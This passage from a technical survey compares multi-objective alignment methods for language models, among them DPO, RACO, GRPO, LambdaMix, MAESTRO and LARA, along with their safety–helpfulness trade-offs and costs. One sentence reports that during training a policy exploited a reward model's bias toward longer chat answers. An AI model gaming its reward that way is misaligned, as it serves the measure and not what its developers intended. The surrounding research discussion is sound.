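2. Add a correction that favours the goal which would otherwise improve least. A constant $c$ limits the size of the correction relative to the average.
3. Cap each goal's coefficient in the correction at the developer's weight for that goal, so that a goal with a weight of 0.2 can't dominate it.

No correction can lower both losses on a pair whose quality and brevity labels disagree, as happens for 60% of the summary pairs. The losses on such a pair are $-\log\sigma(g)$ and $-\log\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the implicit reward gap in favour of the better summary, so any update that lowers one raises the other. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, their weighted sum is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.8$, so the weight determines the balance. At β = 0.1, reaching that minimum multiplies the odds of the better summary by about a million. Improvement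 on both goals has to come from the pairs on which the labels agree, or from what the model learns across different pairs.

The convergence theorem also supports this, since any point where RACO settles is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning the loss has no slope there. The correction changes the path of training and may lead to a better stopping point, but the developer's weights still define the target.

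Chen and colleagues compared RACO with plain weighting and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. Across five weightings on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, RACO gave the best trade-off between quality and brevity. At a quality weight of 0.8, it was the only method that also improved brevity on the Llama model. These scores measure how well the models rank 2,000 held-out pairs, not the summaries they write, and the Manacá experiments showed that the two can differ widely. For quality and faithfulness, the researchers generated new summaries, and RACO again gave the better trade-off.

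On safety prompts, GPT-5.1 compared the models' answers, giving priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons in each of the eight match-ups. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%. The reported percentages are all consistent with 166 comparisons per match-up. If that is the number used, a win rate below about 58% can't be distinguished from a tie, and half of the match-ups at each of these two weightings exceed that threshold. The developer also has to choose $c$. Chen and colleagues used values from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the model.

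A developer who would rather set minimum standards than weights could use MOPO, which Agnihotri (2025) proposed in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*. It maximizes one goal while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, and each round of training has a closed-form update. Agnihotri compared its Pareto fronts with those of other methods using phi-1.5, a small open model, on assistant and summarization tasks. The thesis reports that the method scales to models with several billion parameters and isn't sensitive to its settings. The developer still has to judge where to set the thresholds, and no policy can meet thresholds beyond the Pareto front.

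### Responses missing from the dataset

A penalty written into the loss still requires choosing a number, whether α, $w$, λ or a threshold. The scale problem also remains, since the same α has less effect when annotators agree more often. Where the best policy is the same as under an explicit penalty, the side effects are the same too. For example, a length margin can reduce hedging just as a length penalty can.

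A penalty written into the DPO loss applies only to answers in the dataset, so it can't directly penalise new behaviour that appears during training. Suppose no answer in the dataset is longer than 300 tokens, but the policy starts writing answers of 900 tokens during training. In reinforcement learning, a penalty of 0.01 per token subtracts 9 points from the reward for each of these answers as soon as the policy produces it. The DPO loss includes no answers of that length, so it can discourage them only if what the model learned about length from shorter answers carries over. The same is true of any kind of harmful response missing from the pairs.

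Du and colleagues bound the lost reward and excess cost, but these bounds are tight only if the dataset covers the responses that the trained policies and the best policy would give. They remove this condition in a version of their method that collects new comparisons during training and encourages the policy to try responses that the data cover poorly.

A simpler remedy is to build new pairs from the model's own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave 9,000 harmful prompts to Zephyr-7B, a chat model already trained with DPO, and had it write two answers to each. A classifier identified the harmful answers, and another model ranked the pairs for helpfulness, which left about 1,500 prompts for training. Training on this set with BFPO raised the share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8%, compared with 74.4% for ordinary DPO, and raised the AlpacaEval score from 11.0 to 14.4. The new pairs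 reflect the model before this training, so to account for later changes, a developer has to sample and judge its answers again.

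## Comparing the two approaches and changing the balance later

Training on newly sampled responses helps with or without an explicit penalty, which makes the two approaches hard to compare. A study that compares reinforcement learning with DPO can change three things at once: whether the trade-off is an explicit number, whether training uses new responses or a fixed set, and whether each goal has its own labels and model. Two of the baselines in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) differ in all three ways. Safe RLHF has a multiplier, samples new responses, and scores helpfulness and harm with separate models. DPO on an even mix of helpfulness and safety pairs has no multiplier, uses fixed responses, and combines both kinds of label in one loss. If one baseline does better, the result doesn't show which difference was responsible.

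### Reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B with four methods on about 9,700 instruction examples and 10,800 safety examples. For proximal policy optimization (PPO), they fitted one reward model to the pooled preferences. With the other three methods, they trained the model directly on the preferences. KTO uses single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised training, without a reference model.

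Another language model judged the answers. The last column gives the share of answers to ordinary instructions that were at least as concise as a benchmark answer.

| Training | Harmful answers, BeaverTails (%) | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor (%) | Concise answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 57.9 | 91.4 | 53.4 |
| PPO | 18.0 | 0.4 | 58.4 |
| DPO | 12.6 | 2.6 | 31.7 |
| KTO | 31.2 | 37.1 | 37.8 |
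| ORPO | 39.0 | 50.1 | 53.0 |

In this comparison, PPO's trade-off is as implicit as DPO's because its single reward model was trained on pooled labels, so the results provide no evidence about explicit penalties. DPO's safety results were much closer to PPO's than to those of KTO and ORPO, even though KTO and ORPO trained on the same fixed responses as DPO. The choice of loss can therefore matter more than the choice between reinforcement learning and preference optimization. All four methods gave harmful answers less than 8% of the time on test prompts from the training dataset, so the large differences appeared only on other prompts.

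PPO's lead on conciseness is doubtful. The judge agreed with people on only 63.2% of conciseness verdicts, and another table in the paper implies a score of 17.1% for PPO, which would be the lowest of all. DPO was also trained with a smaller β than PPO (0.1 against 0.4), which alone could have made its answers longer.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much new responses matter by varying how often the policy generated them while keeping the reward source the same. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on chat, using a reward model, and on mathematics, using an automatic check of the answer.

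| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| DPO, fixed responses | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, policy copy refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| DPO, new responses from the current policy | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 58.1 |

Using new responses raised DPO's AlpacaEval win rate by 30 points, far more than the gap between GRPO and DPO with new responses. GRPO did better than DPO on one of the other chat comparisons, so neither algorithm is clearly ahead. Each task had only one reward, so the experiment doesn't test how well either algorithm balances several goals. As a side effect, chat answers grew longer because the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

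DPO has also outperformed GRPO when training on human ratings for two goals. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.159 and raised the emotional awareness score by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. However, GRPO needs a reward for new responses that nobody has rated, and a poor reward could produce the same gap.

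*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares GRPO and DPO on adjusting audio through conversation. GRPO always produced the required format, even without a KL penalty, while DPO often failed to do so at low β. GRPO used both new responses and an explicit penalty of −1 for format errors, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Changing the starting model can reverse which method performs better. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with a method it calls direct reward, using each method's win rate against a Qwen chat model, excluding ties. When training started from that chat model, DPO won 46.9% of the time and direct reward won 72.4%. When it started from a version with further supervised training, DPO won 82.0% and direct reward won 73.8%.

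The theoretical equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning also holds only under certain conditions. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when these conditions fail, DPO can lower its loss while the policy still prefers the losing response. This happens because DPO measures improvement over the reference model, as the Manacá experiments illustrated.

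None of these experiments isolates the effect of making the trade-off explicit. A clean test would train one policy on a reward model fitted to overall preferences and another on a weighted sum of separate reward models. Both would need the same algorithm, starting model and prompts, and both would need to generate new responses throughout training.

### The cost of changing the balance

With an explicit penalty, changing the balance requires another training run. Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model at eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, which took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9 GPU hours per run.

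With preference-only training, the work needed to change the balance depends on the labels. If the developer has separate labels for each goal, changing the mix and retraining may be enough. If each pair has only an overall label, that label already reflects the old trade-off, and the developer may need new ones, which can be expensive. Ali and colleagues, for example, recruited 1,095 people to rate 1,761 prompt–response pairs.

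Changing the mix is also less predictable than changing λ. When Ali and colleagues trained with DPO on toxicity ratings alone, toxicity fell by 0.243. When they added the emotional awareness ratings, toxicity fell by only 0.159, and emotional awareness did not improve significantly.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one adjustable parameter, so making the first response more likely makes the second less likely. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO raises the average reward from 1 to 1.17. With the same true rewards but 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and 5 of each other pair, the average falls to 0.895, and the best response becomes the least likely. A language model is far more flexible, but its responses also share parameters,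 so extra data about one comparison can affect others.

The choice of pairs to label also affects the balance between goals. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), two existing ways of choosing pairs made a Qwen model more harmless but less helpful, while the paper's own method improved both.

A developer could instead train the existing model further on the neglected goal, but this may undo earlier training. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then on chat, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 58.7% to 33.3%, well below its starting accuracy. In the opposite order, the model finished with 54.7% accuracy on mathematics, and its chat win rate rose from 62.8% to 71.9%. Training on both together gave 57.3% accuracy on mathematics and a 65.6% chat win rate.

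### Methods that leave the balance adjustable

Some methods let a developer or user change the balance without another training run. An early one is rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023. It trains one model per goal from the same starting point and averages their parameters:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k$$

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the new model takes 70% of each parameter's value from the helpful model and 30% from the harmless one. But training never optimizes these blended models directly. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a method that adjusts each goal's gradients achieved better trade-offs between the goals than rewarded soups, with the same starting model and data.

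LambdaMix trains the intermediate balances directly. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give each goal an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model. For two goals, each adapted layer has the weights

$$W = W_0 + s\,(w_1 B_1 A_1 + w_2 B_2 A_2)$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, each product $B_k A_k$ is one goal's adapter, and $s$ is a fixed scale. Each training step has four parts.

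1. Choose a pair of weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.
2. Mix the adapters in those proportions and sample a group of responses.
3. Score the responses on both goals, normalize each reward separately as in GDPO, and combine the results using the same weights.
4. Update both adapters.

On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the goal weights after training moved average scores over a range of 1.93 points for helpfulness and 1.98 for harmlessness. Putting the weights in the prompt instead gave ranges of only 0.30 and 0.38. The range also nearly disappeared when training varied only the adapter mix, because every mixture was then trained towards the same balance. The same happened when training varied only the reward weights, because the model was then never trained with different mixtures.

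At equal weights, LambdaMix scored higher on both goals than any of ten separately trained models. It had twice as many adapter parameters as each of them, which may explain part of the gain. The weights control average scores better than the scores of individual answers. On one question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8 as the weight on helpfulness increased from 0 to 0.5 to 1.

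MAESTRO, the method Lee and colleagues used for the hunting example, puts the weights in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, it draws weightings from a distribution, scores the responses, and shifts the distribution towards weightings that scored low. PPO then trains the policy on the weighted sum of rewards.

None of the three fixed distributions that Lee and colleagues tried worked well for every pair of goals. Concentrating on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. But a low weighted score doesn't necessarily mean the policy needs more training. Suppose the best policies lie on a straight line from 8 on helpfulness and 2 on safety to 2 on helpfulness and 8 on safety. The best possible weighted score is then 8 when all the weight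 is on one goal, but only 5 when the weights are equal.

These results do not settle how well a prompt can control the balance. Changing the prompt had little effect in the LambdaMix experiments, but MAESTRO covered a wide range of trade-offs. The two teams used different models and training algorithms, and Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO.

Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA) leaves the model unchanged and applies the balance while the model generates answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find λ for a chosen limit on average cost.

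1. Sample 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and score them with a reward model and a cost model.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each response by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, as in the exact solution, and calculate the average cost.
3. Raise λ if the average exceeds the limit and lower it if there is room to spare. The average cost never rises with λ, so a binary search finds the right value.
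4. For each new request, sample several responses and return the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

With Llama 3.2-3B, this gave answers that the scoring models rated as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off. LARA can only choose among answers the starting model already gives, so it can't meet a limit that requires safer ones.

The table compares the costs. The GPU hours are from Lee and colleagues' tests with two goals.

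| Method | Preparation | To change the balance | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per balance | 11 runs, 101.94 GPU hours | Train again | None |
| Rewarded soups | One run per goal, 18.53 GPU hours | Average the parameters again | None |
| LambdaMix | One run, 32,000 responses | Change the adapter mix | None after merging |
| MAESTRO | One run, 8.95 GPU hours | Edit the prompt | A slightly longer prompt |
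| LARA | No policy training, 40,000 scored responses | Search for a new λ | Several responses to sample and score |

All of these methods need a separate score for each goal, so a developer with only overall preference labels can't use them without more labelling. An adjustable balance also lets users turn harmlessness down. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings before release and restricting them where necessary.

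### What an outsider can inspect

The value of an explicit λ is hard to interpret by itself. Chittepu and colleagues calculated λ for several limits, keeping the Llama model, the scoring models and the prompts the same and choosing the best of 20 responses each time.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
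| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |

Increasing λ tenfold between the last two settings changes the average cost by only 0.14, because the method already picks the safest available answers most of the time. λ alone therefore doesn't show how much more cautious one setting is than another. The λ needed to meet a given limit also depends on the set of prompts.

To interpret λ, an outsider also needs the reward and cost models, which determine the scale of the scores, and the details of any normalization. LambdaMix, for example, normalizes rewards as GDPO does, so its weights don't set a fixed trade-off between raw scores. If the developer publishes the scoring models and the formula, anyone can score the two fireworks answers and see which one training favours.

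With preference-only training, an outsider can find evidence in the data by counting the pairs for each goal and scoring them again with another model, as Djuhera and colleagues did. The instructions to the judge are also evidence. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* includes its judge prompts, which contain an instruction not to penalize differences in reasoning length caused by different effort settings. This shows that the developers did not intend the labels to favour brief reasoning, but it does not show how much helpfulness the trained model loses for the sake of safety.

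If the weights of the trained model and its reference model are public, an outsider can estimate that exchange rate. They collect several answers to each prompt, score them for helpfulness and harm, and measure how $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ changes with each score. The ratio of the two effects estimates the exchange rate, since β cancels out of the ratio. This works for either approach if the trained model is close to the exact solution, but the estimate leaves out the reference model's own tendencies and depends on the scales of the outsider's scores.

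An outsider can only test a closed model by sampling its answers and judging them, and the result can depend on the judge. In the LARA experiments, GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with λ, although the reward and cost models' scores showed a clear trade-off. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. When a judge's ratings for the two goals are so strongly correlated, they can fail to show a change in the balance between them.
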